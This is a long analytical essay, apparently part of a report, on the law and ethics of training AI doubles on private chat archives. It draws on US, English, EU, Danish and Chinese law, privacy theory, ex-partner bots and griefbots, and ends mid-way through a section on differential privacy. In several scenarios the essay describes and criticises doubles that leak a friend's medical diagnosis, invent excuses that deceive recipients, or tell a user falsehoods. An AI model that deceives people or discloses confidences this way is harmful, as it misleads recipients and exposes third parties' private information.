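Intrusion upon seclusion covers deliberately prying into another person's private affairs in a highly offensive way, and it requires no publicity. It is hard to apply to Tom because Nadia sent him the messages herself. If her ex had copied them from her unlocked phone, he would be liable whether or not he trained a model on them. If a model inferred her illness from a cancelled dinner and a parking question, she could argue that the analysis itself was the intrusion, but a court would have to extend the tort to cover information that Tom already had.

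American courts have mostly limited breach of confidence, which seems the natural claim here, to relationships such as doctor and patient. If Tom were Nadia's lawyer, he would owe her professional duties that a friend does not. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, written after OpenAI released its plugin, advises law firms to treat AI with access to messages as "a governed technology rather than a personal convenience". It also suggests keeping highly sensitive matters out of texts.

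English courts protect confidences between friends much more readily. Under the traditional test, from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1969), the information must be confidential, and the recipient must have received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence and used it without authority, normally to the other person's detriment. In *Stephens v Avery* (1988), a woman had told a friend in confidence about her sexual relationship with another woman, and the friend told a newspaper. The judge ruled that the women's friendship was not in itself a reason to dismiss the claim. "Haven't told anyone at work yet" is a fairly clear signal that Nadia expected similar discretion.

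English law has also recognised a claim for misuse of private information since *Campbell v MGN* (2004). That case concerned newspaper reports of the model Naomi Campbell's treatment for drug addiction. A court asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighs it against the other side's freedom of expression. The claim does not require disclosure to a wide audience. Tom's aunt could bring this claim too, although she never wrote to him, because it doesn't depend on a relationship between them.

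English law might even cover training. The test in *Coco* refers to "use" rather than publication, and in *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010) the Court of Appeal held that someone could breach a confidence by examining or copying private documents without authority. The documents in that case were a husband's files on an office computer system, which his wife's brothers had no right to look at. Tom, however, has every right to read his own chats, so Nadia would have to persuade a court that he could keep and reread her message but not train on it, and then show that private training had harmed her. She would probably find this difficult.

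| Claim | Private training | The double tells Ben | The public model reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of private facts (US) | No | Usually no; possible if colleagues count as a special audience | Yes, in states that recognise the tort |
| Intrusion (US) | No, if Tom obtained the messages properly | No | No |
| Breach of confidence (US) | Very unlikely | Only in a special relationship, such as lawyer and client | Same |
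| Breach of confidence or misuse of private information (England) | Arguable but weak | Good claim | Strong claim |

American federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties could sue for damages over the false alerts, while 6,332 people whose reports had stayed in the company's files could not. A personal model that nobody else uses resembles the reports that were never sent out. State courts have their own rules, but they would also ask what harm Nadia had suffered.

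When a double discloses something, Tom may say that he never decided to reveal it. That is a weak excuse if he connected the double to his account and let it answer without checking its replies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The case involved a company and a customer, but the same reasoning applies easily to a double that writes from Tom's number. Tom would have a better argument where a tort requires an intentional act.

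### Copyright in private messages

Copying a message can infringe copyright even if nobody else sees the copy, which is unusual among these claims. Nadia owns the copyright in any sufficiently original message she wrote. Owning his phone doesn't give Tom the right to reproduce her words, just as owning the paper doesn't give the recipient of a letter the right to reproduce its text.

*Salinger v. Random House* (1987) is the leading American case. Ian Hamilton was writing a biography of the novelist J. D. Salinger and had read Salinger letters that the recipients or others had given to university libraries. After Salinger objected, Hamilton replaced many quotations with close paraphrases. A federal appeals court still blocked the book because it used too much of Salinger's unpublished expression. Hamilton could report the facts in the letters, since copyright does not protect facts.

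That last point severely limits Nadia's protection. Copyright may let her stop Tom from copying a long, funny account of her day at the hospital, but not from telling Ben that she has MS, which is the fact she most wants to keep secret.

Many messages are also too short to qualify for copyright. American law requires only a little creativity, but the Copyright Office does not register single words or short phrases. "Running late" has no copyright, and "it's MS. haven't told anyone at work yet" probably doesn't either. The average message in Guo's archive had only about 12 words, so a large part of a typical archive may be unprotected. A breakup message of several paragraphs is more likely to qualify. European courts may accept shorter texts. In *Infopaq* (2009), the CJEU held that an 11-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

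If Nadia sued over the messages that qualify, Tom would rely on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Tom copied everything, and the messages were unpublished, and both facts count against him. But his use was private, and the messages had no market, which helps his case.

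Trial courts reached different results on AI training in 2025:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence presented, while suggesting that authors could win other cases by proving that AI-generated works would flood the market for their own.
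- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge rejected fair use for a legal research tool trained on material from Westlaw, the product it was meant to compete with.

Tom's position looks better than that of most companies in these cases, because he obtained the messages lawfully and his model does not compete with anything Nadia sells. But the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that the model gave users infringing copies of their books, so the ruling offers little support for a model that recites Nadia's messages. If Tom published such a model, his fair use claim would be much weaker.

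European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be a copy of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the pictures. A few days later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised and could output. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Nadia would need evidence that the model could reproduce one of her protected messages, not just evidence that Tom had trained it on that message.

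English law can also help the sender when a recipient passes on a letter. The Duchess of Sussex won claims for copyright infringement and misuse of private information after the *Mail on Sunday* printed parts of a letter she had written to her father. She won without a full trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2021. Most texts between friends will be less carefully written than her five-page letter.

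Even a good copyright claim may not be worth bringing. An American author normally has to register a work before suing, and cannot recover statutory damages, the fixed sums that make small cases worthwhile, for infringement that began before registration. Few people register their texts, so Nadia would have to prove a financial loss, which she probably hasn't suffered, or ask the court to order Tom to stop. Such an order could be useful if he had published the model, but she would have to pay for a copyright case when her concern is privacy.

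### Digital replicas and impersonation

Lawmakers have responded to deepfakes by giving people rights over their faces and voices. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create such a right across the United States. As introduced in May 2026, the bill defined a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" and appears in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. Another draft, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), also refers to a person's voice or visual likeness. A model that writes exactly like Nadia but doesn't reproduce her face or voice would fall outside the bill's definition.

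The right might matter if Nadia's ex used her voice messages to make the model speak in her voice. Under the introduced bill, he would be liable if he knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public. He would not be liable for keeping one for himself, and probably not for using it in a private call to Ben. The bill also covered products designed mainly to imitate "a specifically identified individual". That might include a public app sold as Nadia's voice, but not a general tool that clones whichever voice the user uploads.

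The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it through a procedure that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected on free speech grounds. *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it.

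Some state laws also protect a person's name, so they can apply to text in limited cases. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 2024, covers a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. California lets people sue when someone uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. If Nadia's ex sold a chatbot called "Nadia" and used her full name to advertise it, she could have a claim even if it used no picture or recording of her. These laws would do little to help her against a free, unnamed model that only copied her way of writing.

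Laws against impersonation are more useful because they cover messages. In California, it is a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and the victim can also sue. Texas has a similar offence that expressly includes texts and instant messages. Either law could apply if Nadia's ex posed as her and sent insults to her colleagues, whether he wrote them himself or used a model. Fraud laws would apply if he asked her colleagues for money.

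But these offences require a bad purpose. Tom would probably not commit one by letting a double answer his friends as him, since he has consented to the use of his own identity. He would probably not commit one by building a model of Nadia and chatting with it alone, either. And if he showed friends an obvious joke in her style, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he meant to deceive or hurt anyone.

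Denmark's reform has the same limitation as the American bill. The government introduced it on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill follows a political agreement from June 2025 and allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) (roughly, "Culture minister wants to ban the sharing of AI copies of people"), the minister, Zenia Stampe, says she wants to secure people's right to their own body and voice and hopes the law will take effect at New Year.

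An earlier draft would have required the imitated person's consent before anyone made such content available, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained in January. The protection would have lasted 50 years after the person's death. According to the IP Helpdesk (2026), people could also have reported unauthorised imitations to online platforms as illegal content. But section 73a of that draft, which Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* discusses, concerned imitations of physical characteristics. Writing style is not a physical characteristic, so the reform seems unlikely to cover a text-only model of Nadia.

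Dennemeyer also points to the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. One rule requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This rule could apply to text and would help anyone who writes to a double. However, it is unclear whether Tom would count as a provider if he built a double only for his own chats, and the rule would not require consent from the people in the archive.

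### China

Article 72 of China's Personal Information Protection Law excludes individuals who handle personal information for "personal or family affairs", wording that resembles the GDPR's household exemption. The exclusion probably covers private training on one's own chats, but probably not publishing the model or offering it as a service. It does not apply to China's Civil Code, which protects privacy and generally prohibits handling another person's private information without their express consent. Nadia might therefore have a claim in China that she would lack in the United States, though it would be easier to prove after a disclosure.

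New Chinese rules may apply to tools such as "Ex-partner.skill" if a company runs them for the public. The rules cover AI services that simulate people's personality traits, thought patterns and communication styles to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That description fits an imitation in text alone, which the American and Danish bills do not cover. The requirements that Latham & Watkins highlight include safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and elderly users. They mainly protect the person talking to the simulated ex, not the ex.

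A separate draft on "digital humans" focuses more on the person imitated. It would require explicit consent to create a virtual representation from someone's likeness, voice or other personal data, according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*. Providers would also need separate consent before using sensitive information for modelling, and would have to delete personal information when someone withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). If these rules applied to a hosted model of Nadia, she could refuse to let the company build it.

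The draft rules may not apply to a model that only writes. Li (2026) reports in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* that the draft defines digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour, using technologies such as computer graphics. An animated Nadia would fit this definition much better than a WeChat contact with her old profile picture. The draft also covers only services provided to the public, so it would not cover an ex who ran the model at home. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), the public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and the regulator still had to process the responses after that.

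## Is one participant's consent morally enough?

In most places Tom can lawfully train a model on his chats at home, but he could obey the law and still wrong Nadia. His consent clearly covers his own messages. Whether he also needs hers depends on what he does with them, and a single training run can involve three different acts:

- learning to write like Tom, with Nadia's messages as context;
- storing Nadia's secrets, in the model's weights or in a searchable index, where other people might get at them;
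- creating a double of Nadia.

An argument that justifies the first may not justify the other two, so Tom can't defend all three by saying that the chats are his.

### Diaries and memoirs

People are free to reread, remember and write about their old messages. Tom took part in every conversation in his archive, which is probably the fullest record he has of ten years of his life. If everyone who appeared in a life story could forbid it, few people could tell theirs honestly, and those who had behaved worst would have the most reason to object. A woman writing about a violent marriage, for example, shouldn't need her ex-husband's permission.

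This argument is persuasive for learning Tom's style. His style already owes something to his friends, because people pick up one another's phrases without asking permission. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) mentions the artist Michelle Huang, who used GPT-3 and her childhood diaries to talk to a version of her younger self. The diaries presumably describe relatives and classmates, but it would be odd to say she needed consent from all of them.

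Memoirists have duties to the people they write about. G. Thomas Couser, a scholar of life writing, argues in *Vulnerable Subjects* (2004) that the ethical stakes are higher when the relationship is closer and the person described is more vulnerable. Changing someone's words can also be a wrong in itself. For *The Dolphin* (1973), the poet Robert Lowell altered letters from Elizabeth Hardwick, the wife he had left, and used them in sonnets. His friend Elizabeth Bishop read the poems before publication and admired them, but told him that "art just isn't worth that much." She accepted that writers use their own lives, but she asked whether he was violating a trust, and said it would be different if Hardwick had agreed or if he had left the letters unchanged.

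Bishop's complaint applies even more to a model of Nadia, which can produce any number of sentences she never wrote. Readers of Tom's diary know they are getting his account of her, whereas the model's replies seem to be Nadia's own answers to questions nobody has asked her.

A memoirist also chooses each sentence and can leave out a diagnosis. When a double answers Ben, nobody has chosen what to leave out unless Tom reads the reply before it goes out. People copy books as well as models, so copying alone matters less than the fact that anyone with a copy of the model can ask it something new, while every copy of a book contains the same sentences.

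Tom could address most of these concerns by keeping the model to himself and approving every draft. The model would then be a writing aid, and the comparison with a diary would hold fairly well. The comparison would not hold for a model that answers strangers as Tom on its own, or for one that speaks as Nadia.

### What Tom accepted when Nadia confided in him

When Nadia wrote that she hadn't told anyone at work, Tom answered kindly and let her believe he would keep quiet. She cannot take the information back. If people could change the terms of a confidence after hearing it, nobody could safely confide in anyone.

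In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok gives several reasons for keeping confidences. People should have some control over information about themselves, close relationships depend on being able to share secrets, and a promise of silence creates a further obligation. The first two reasons apply even though Tom never explicitly promised anything.

Tom could reply that he has kept his word. Most of his messages, such as "running late", were never confidential. Nadia knew that his phone would store what she wrote and that he might read it again. He has told nobody about her diagnosis if it never leaves his laptop.

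That is a good defence of private training, but keeping a secret also means protecting it from exposure. Tom would be careless if he left a printed copy of the chat in a café, even if nobody read it. Publishing the model's weights or letting it answer on Telegram is similarly careless. Researchers still know little about how much a model retains of messages used only as context, which gives Tom a reason to be more careful.

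A duty of confidence protects people who confide in someone. Tom's aunt may have told only his mother about her MS, in which case she and Tom had no understanding that he would keep it private. He surely still owes her discretion, so that duty must have another source.

### Co-owning a secret

Sandra Petronio, a communication researcher, developed a theory of how people manage private information together. According to *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002), people feel that they own their private information, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner with some responsibility for it. The co-owners then need rules about who else may know, how much those people may learn, and who decides. Unclear or broken rules lead to what Petronio calls boundary turbulence.

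Tom and Nadia had rules for a chat between friends, and neither of them was thinking of a language model. Building one could change who learns about Nadia's illness, so on this account Tom should discuss it with her instead of deciding alone. Tom also has a stake under the theory, because the jokes, plans and arguments in their chat are as much his as hers.

But co-ownership leaves open which decisions the owners have to make together. Co-owners of a house can each use the kitchen without asking, but they need each other's agreement to sell the house. Training a model to learn Tom's style seems similar to using the kitchen. Giving other people access to a model that contains Nadia's diagnosis is more like giving them keys to the house. The comparison doesn't cover a model that imitates Nadia, because texting Tom didn't make her voice and opinions joint property.

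Petronio's theory is also mainly descriptive. It explains why Nadia would feel betrayed if she found out about the model. To conclude that Tom had wronged her, we must also claim that she was entitled to her expectations. Her remark about work supports that claim for the diagnosis, but nothing comparable supports it for a message about being late.

### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), helps decide what people are entitled to expect. Every setting has norms about who may share what information with whom, and under what conditions. For example, a doctor may share a patient's symptom with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Hussain and colleagues describe a flow of information by five features, which help identify what changes when Tom uses a model.

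| | Nadia tells Tom | Tom trains a model | Tom's double tells Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Nadia | Tom | The double, in Tom's name |
| Recipient | Tom | Software on his computer, or a hosting company | Ben |
| Subject | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia |
| Information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis, with years of other messages | Her diagnosis |
| Condition | Confidence between friends | Tom's settings and any company's terms | Ben asked |

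On this view, Tom's consent does little to justify using the messages. Consent is one of the conditions a setting can place on sharing information, and among friends the consent needed to pass on a diagnosis is usually that of the person who is ill. The theory also covers Tom's aunt, because norms about health information apply to her whether or not she confided in him. Wellyanto and colleagues apply the theory to whole archives, arguing that people who write in a private channel have not consented to their messages entering a setting with different rules on storage, training and legal access.

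In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum presumes against a new flow of information that breaks established norms, unless its defenders can show that it serves the values of the setting better. A model that helped Tom keep up with his friends while he recovered from a stroke might meet that test. One that let him skip reading their messages probably would not, since friends write to each other partly in order to be read.

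The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. Some friends would find a model of their group chat hilarious and others would be appalled, and people sending messages in 2016 had no expectations about fine-tuning. The theory also offers little help in judging a double of Nadia that only Tom talks to, since no information about her reaches anyone new and any wrong to her would come from the double speaking for her.

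### People who are not part of the agreement

Tom gets a useful tool, and other people carry the risk that it leaks. In *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025) call this a negative externality, the economist's term for harm that one person's choice imposes on others. They examined the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and cameras. Some manufacturers acknowledged that their products record visitors and passers-by, but their disclaimers left the ethical responsibility to the device's owner. WeClone's advice to obtain "appropriate authorization" likewise leaves that responsibility to the person who trains the model.

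The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected data through Facebook. Hussain and colleagues recount that it obtained the data of people who had agreed to take a survey and also of their friends, who had not agreed and did not know. The survey takers had consented for themselves, but they had no right to consent for anyone else.

Owners may not notice that they are making a choice for others. Tom, for example, may never have considered that his export contains Nadia's medical history. Hussain and colleagues cite a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell in which a person has to realise that data are being transferred, recognise that someone else has a stake in them, and then respect that stake. They also cite Franz and Benlian, who argue from experiments that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences.

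Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that people who would respond by collecting more consents misunderstand what makes data valuable and dangerous. Privacy law usually governs the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data. Viljoen also considers the "horizontal" relations between people who resemble one another, because what a company learns from some of them lets it predict things about the rest.

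Suppose a company hosts thousands of personal models and learns from messages like Nadia's how people write in the months before an MS diagnosis. It could then flag a stranger as a likely patient. Tom and Nadia might both have consented, but the stranger has not, and the company never had occasion to ask because it learned the pattern without taking anything from the stranger. Individual consent can't settle which uses of data are acceptable, however many people give it. Viljoen concludes that people should decide this collectively, through democratic institutions.

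This argument is strong for hosting companies but weak for Tom's laptop, because one archive reveals little about the population, and a public body that supervised what people did with their own letters would intrude more than the model does. Giving up on consent also has a drawback for Nadia. If her agreement cannot justify a use of data, her refusal may not be able to stop one. Viljoen accepts that some collection without individual consent could be legitimate for a public purpose, but Nadia might reasonably want her refusal to count even then.

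### May one member of a group chat stop the other five?

Suppose six friends have shared a chat for seven years. Five of them want a model that imitates the whole group, as Miller's did, but the sixth, Nadia, refuses.

Suppose five members of a six-person group chat want to train a model on it and the sixth objects. If the freedom to use one's own past is what matters, she has no veto, and any of the five could train a model on their own messages. If confidentiality is what matters, she can forbid them to use anything she confided, even if they outvote her, because only she can release them from a duty they owe to her. She has no such power over what the others wrote about themselves.

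Under Petronio's theory, the six should negotiate, but the theory contains no voting rule. Giving Nadia an absolute veto would treat the shared history as hers alone, and majority rule would let the other five treat her messages as theirs. Under contextual integrity, it matters what members could expect when they wrote, so a group that had always shared its best lines with outsiders would differ from a support group for people with MS. In the support group, even unanimous agreement would not cover the relatives whom members had discussed. Viljoen's approach favours a joint decision with limits on what the model is for, and gives reason to doubt both a single veto and five separate consents.

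These answers conflict less if Nadia's refusal covers only part of the model. She should be able to keep out her own messages, other people's messages that reveal her private affairs, and any imitation of her. The other five can still train the model on the remaining messages, though it will have gaps. They will have to check their own replies as well as her messages, since Tom's reply about his aunt also revealed Nadia's diagnosis. If the group spent a whole winter discussing her divorce, they may have to leave out all the messages from that winter.

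A veto over the whole archive would be far more drastic. If each of n people agrees with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

P = qⁿ

If five other people each have a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 59%. For the 2,949 conversation partners in the Personal Imitation Game, it would be about one in seven trillion even if each had a 99% chance of agreeing. Requiring everyone's consent would in effect ban training on a long archive. That would be justified only if merely learning Tom's style wronged everyone he had ever written to, and none of the five positions convincingly supports that claim.

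### A double of oneself

Tom's freedom matters most when he builds an AI double of himself. If he leaves out other people's secrets and reads each draft before sending it, his friends have little reason to object. If the double replies without his review, it raises a separate question about the recipients, who think they are talking to Tom.

Researchers have studied how people feel about being cloned, though mostly with imagined systems. Patrick Lee, Ning Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon presented 20 people with eight scenarios involving AI clones. According to The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, the participants had three main worries:

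- a clone could exploit their identity or displace them, which the researchers called "doppelgänger-phobia";
- being replicated could make them feel less unique and disturb their sense of who they were;
- someone who talked to a clone of a person they knew could get a false picture of that person or become too attached to the clone.

Nadia could have the first and third worries about a model of her even if it never revealed a secret. Twenty people's reactions to scenarios can show which concerns exist but not how common they are.

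The study in *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) included friends of the people imitated. The researchers first interviewed 14 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight ideas for clones. One clone would comment on friends' posts to keep its owner active online, and another would invent messages to turn down invitations. Six of the 14 users then each recruited three friends to chat with a clone of them, which the researchers had made by giving GPT-4 some of that user's conversations. The six users later read the chat logs.

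Participants saw convenience and comfort in the clones, but also thought they would make a person seem less authentic and make everyone more suspicious online. People tended to match their own behaviour to their clone's to avoid awkward mismatches. Tom might therefore find himself writing more like his model, a drawback he probably did not consider when he agreed to be imitated.

Tom's consent to the invitation clone is not enough, because the clone also affects the people who receive its messages. If Nadia invites him to dinner and the clone makes up an excuse, she has been deceived, whether or not Tom agreed to it. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues also discuss the "replicant effect", an earlier finding that people trusted Airbnb profiles less when they believed AI had written them. Once Nadia learns about the clone, she may doubt the messages Tom writes himself.

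Tom could also build a double that only he talks to. Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six potential users about chatbots that imitate their own user. They think such chatbots could help with self-reflection, but could also confuse users about their identity and reinforce negative thoughts. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) similarly warns that a clone that repeats someone's harsh self-talk could start a downward spiral. Even a voluntary likeness can be unsettling. The singer Grimes, for example, called her chatbot's command of her inner monologue "terrifying".

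None of this research put people in Nadia's position. The friends in the *Social Media Clones* study took part as people who might talk to a clone, and the people who were cloned had supplied the data themselves. There seems to be no published study of how people react to discovering that someone else has built a model of them from private chats.

### A double of a former lover

People who build an AI double of an ex usually say they do it to recover from the breakup. Zhang (2026), in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, quotes a user who could "finally say the things I never got to say". Another user realised the ex had been less ideal than remembered. A third uploaded thousands of messages, eventually broke up with the double too, and found it easier to move on.

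These users have a reasonable argument. People have long rehearsed conversations with former partners in their heads and written letters they never sent. Therapists use a related exercise, the "empty chair", in which a client talks to someone they imagine sitting in it. If nobody else sees the chat and the user knows that it is fiction, the former partner suffers no identifiable loss.

But an unsent letter contains only the writer's words. 凤凰网 reported that one woman's digital ex told her that the man who had betrayed her in real life was "dead" and that it had been with her all along. Another user said the double's tone was very similar to the real person's, but that it was easier to win over. The tool uses messages that someone wrote in love to produce affection that the same person has since withdrawn. It lets the other person continue, on their own terms, a relationship that the ex ended.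 Many people would feel violated to learn of this, even if no secret had leaked.

How serious this is depends on what the user does with the double. Chatting with it privately for a few evenings is close to writing a letter and not sending it. Showing the double to friends, publishing it or letting it write to anyone else can't be defended in the same way, because other people would form their opinion of the ex from things the ex never said. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant whom Zhang interviewed, suggests that couples could use a digital ex to reflect on past problems and strengthen their present bond. That would let a new partner question an imitation of the ex, built from chats the ex had every reason to think were private.

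Asking an ex for consent to build a chatbot of them is awkward and might upset them, and it would be wrong to ask after an abusive relationship or a request for no further contact. But the difficulty of asking does not amount to permission. Someone who wants to work through a breakup can write a letter, see a counsellor or describe the relationship to an ordinary chatbot without uploading the other person's messages. These alternatives may feel less vivid because they leave out the ex's messages, but those messages belong to the ex.

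Privacy is a major concern in the public debate, Zhang reports, along with whether talking to a digital ex is unfaithful to a new partner or encourages dependence. A lawyer named Zhong warned that using an ex's chat records or online posts without consent could break personal information laws. Zhou Tianyi, who created the "colleague.skill" tool that developers adapted into the ex-partner version, had cautioned against using it to "copy" people. The ex-partner tool's page states that it is for "personal reflection and emotional healing only" and rules out harassment, stalking and privacy invasion, according to Oddity Central's *People Are Creating Digital Versions of Their Ex-Partners*. The disclaimer assumes that building the double does not itself invade privacy, which is the point in dispute.

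### A double of a dead friend

Roman Mazurenko died before anyone could ask for his consent to be imitated by a chatbot. In 2016, his closest friend, Eugenia Kuyda, built a bot that wrote as he had, using Luka, a chatbot app made by the start-up she ran. The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* recounts that she asked his friends and relatives for the messages they had received from him and left out those that were too personal. Ten people gave her permission to use their conversations, according to DFC's *A Digital Memorial Comes To Life* (2016).

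Kuyda therefore had the agreement of the people who had received the messages, but not of the person the bot imitated, who had written most of what it learned from. ArtsJournal's *When Her Best Friend Was Killed* quotes a report that she had struggled with whether it was right to bring him back this way, and that it had given her nightmares.

The bot comforted people who loved him. "There was a lot I didn't know about my child," his mother said in Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016), adding that she was getting to know him by reading what he had thought about different subjects. He had written those messages to friends, and his mother was now learning things from them that he had not told her. He might have been glad for her to know some of these things, but adult children often keep things from their parents on purpose. Kuyda's filter depended on her guess about which things he would have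 wanted his mother to know.

The philosopher George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that people can be wronged by what happens after they die. On his account, the person wronged is the one who was once alive and cared about what would happen later, much as breaking a deathbed promise wrongs the person to whom it was made. This fits ordinary attitudes to confidence, since few people think that Tom could reveal Nadia's secrets the day after her funeral. Harm to a dead person's reputation can matter too. *Governing ghostbots*, by Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, lists reputation with privacy, property and personal data among the interests that bots of the dead may threaten.

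A person's known wishes should carry most weight. According to a report quoted in DFC, Mazurenko once wrote, in an application for start-up funding, about the gap between how people live today and how they grieve. His interest in new forms of mourning makes it somewhat more likely that he would have approved, but it falls far short of agreeing to be imitated. Many others left no evidence of their wishes. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) points out that some people now imitated by AI died before the technology existed, so they could not have foreseen it or consented to it.

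One of its examples is Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018. His parents created an AI version of him to talk to journalists and members of Congress about gun reform. They may well be right about what he would have wanted, and nobody has a better claim to speak about his death. But using an imitation of him to argue for a policy publicly attributes particular opinions to him, and that requires more evidence of his views than having a bot greet his friends in a familiar way. His parents could also argue for gun reform in their own names.

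A close likeness also affects mourners. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes ways to study AI copies of personalities, observes that a system built to resemble a dead person as closely as possible is also built to be hard to disbelieve. That may not be good for someone who is grieving, and the paper argues that the decision should not be left to default settings.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both sides. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), they distinguish the "data donor", whose messages go into the bot, from the "data recipient", who holds the messages after the donor's death, and the "service interactant", who talks to the bot. Kuyda's bot lacked the donor's consent, although its users could choose whether to talk to it. The paper also imagines the reverse case, in which an elderly parent secretly pays for a 20-year subscription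 to a bot of themselves, meant to comfort their adult children. After the funeral, one child does not want the bot but keeps receiving messages in the parent's voice, under a contract that only the parent could cancel.

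## What can protect partners when not everyone can be asked?

Tom can't ask a friend who has died, an ex who has blocked him or a Tinder match whose surname he never knew. He can still treat their silence as a refusal and leave them out of the training data. With every other safeguard, some of their words or secrets go into the model, and the aim is to limit what comes out.

### Before training

Leaving out everyone who has not agreed, as Shi and colleagues did for *IMPersona*, removes all of those people's own messages. But Tom loses part of his archive, perhaps including some of his longest conversations, and what others wrote about the people left out remains. If Nadia refuses, Tom's chat with his sister may still contain "how did nadia take the diagnosis?", and a search for her name will not find messages that call her only "N" or "poor thing".

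Tom therefore also has to look for sensitive passages in the chats he keeps. Software can find some of them. Szep and colleagues searched their hospital letters for personal details using fixed rules for phone numbers and dates, several rounds of detection by a language model, and a manual check. The language model found almost every name but also flagged many words that weren't names. The details it missed were nearly always variants of ones it had already listed. Chats are harder to search because friends use nicknames and misspell things, and many secrets contain no name or number. A language model could flag sensitive subjects too, but if it runs on a company's servers, the check sends the secrets to that company.

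Replacing names protects people from a stranger who searches for them, but not when the story itself identifies them. Anyone who was at Nadia's wedding will recognise "[PERSON] fainted during the speeches and a week later they found out it was MS". If Tom uses the same code for Nadia throughout, one such story also identifies her in every other message that uses it. A new code in each conversation avoids this, but then the model can't learn that the friend with MS is also the friend who hates karaoke. Wellyanto and colleagues accept that removing names may limit what a system can recall.

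Replacing names with codes can also make a double's messages read badly. After Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a model on care plans with masked details, it produced more than twice as many placeholders as before. A double that did the same would text Ben about "[PERSON]". Invented names read better, but the double might tell Ben that Laura has MS, and he may think it means a Laura he knows.

Tom could drop his partners' messages and train only on his own. The model would pick up his spelling and favourite phrases, but the training data wouldn't show what he was answering when he wrote "no way, congratulations!!". The model therefore wouldn't be trained on replying to someone, which is the task it has to perform. As a compromise, he could replace Nadia's message with a general description, such as "a friend shares bad news about her health", though nobody seems to have tested how well this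 works for a personal model. With either method, Tom's reply about his aunt would stay in the training data unless he removed it too.

### Choices during training

Loss masking is the easiest protection to apply, since it takes one setting and leaves the replies with their context, but it doesn't cover secrets that Tom repeats. He could also mask the word "MS" in his own reply, so that the model isn't trained to write it. But he would have to find every such word, and "my aunt has had it for 20 years and she still cycles" is a strong hint even without the name of the illness.

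Wang and Li suggest that LoRA could help preserve privacy, because their LoRA models rarely produced anything close to a training text in freely generated text. They also found almost no copying when they trained only a model's last layers, but an earlier study they cite had ranked a similar method as the leakiest, using exposure and membership inference. How safe a method looks can evidently depend on the test, so Tom shouldn't count on LoRA to protect anyone.

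### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of training data can change the trained model. For each training record, the software calculates the change that the record would make to the weights and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds the changes together, mixes in random noise and updates the model. The guarantee is

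P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ
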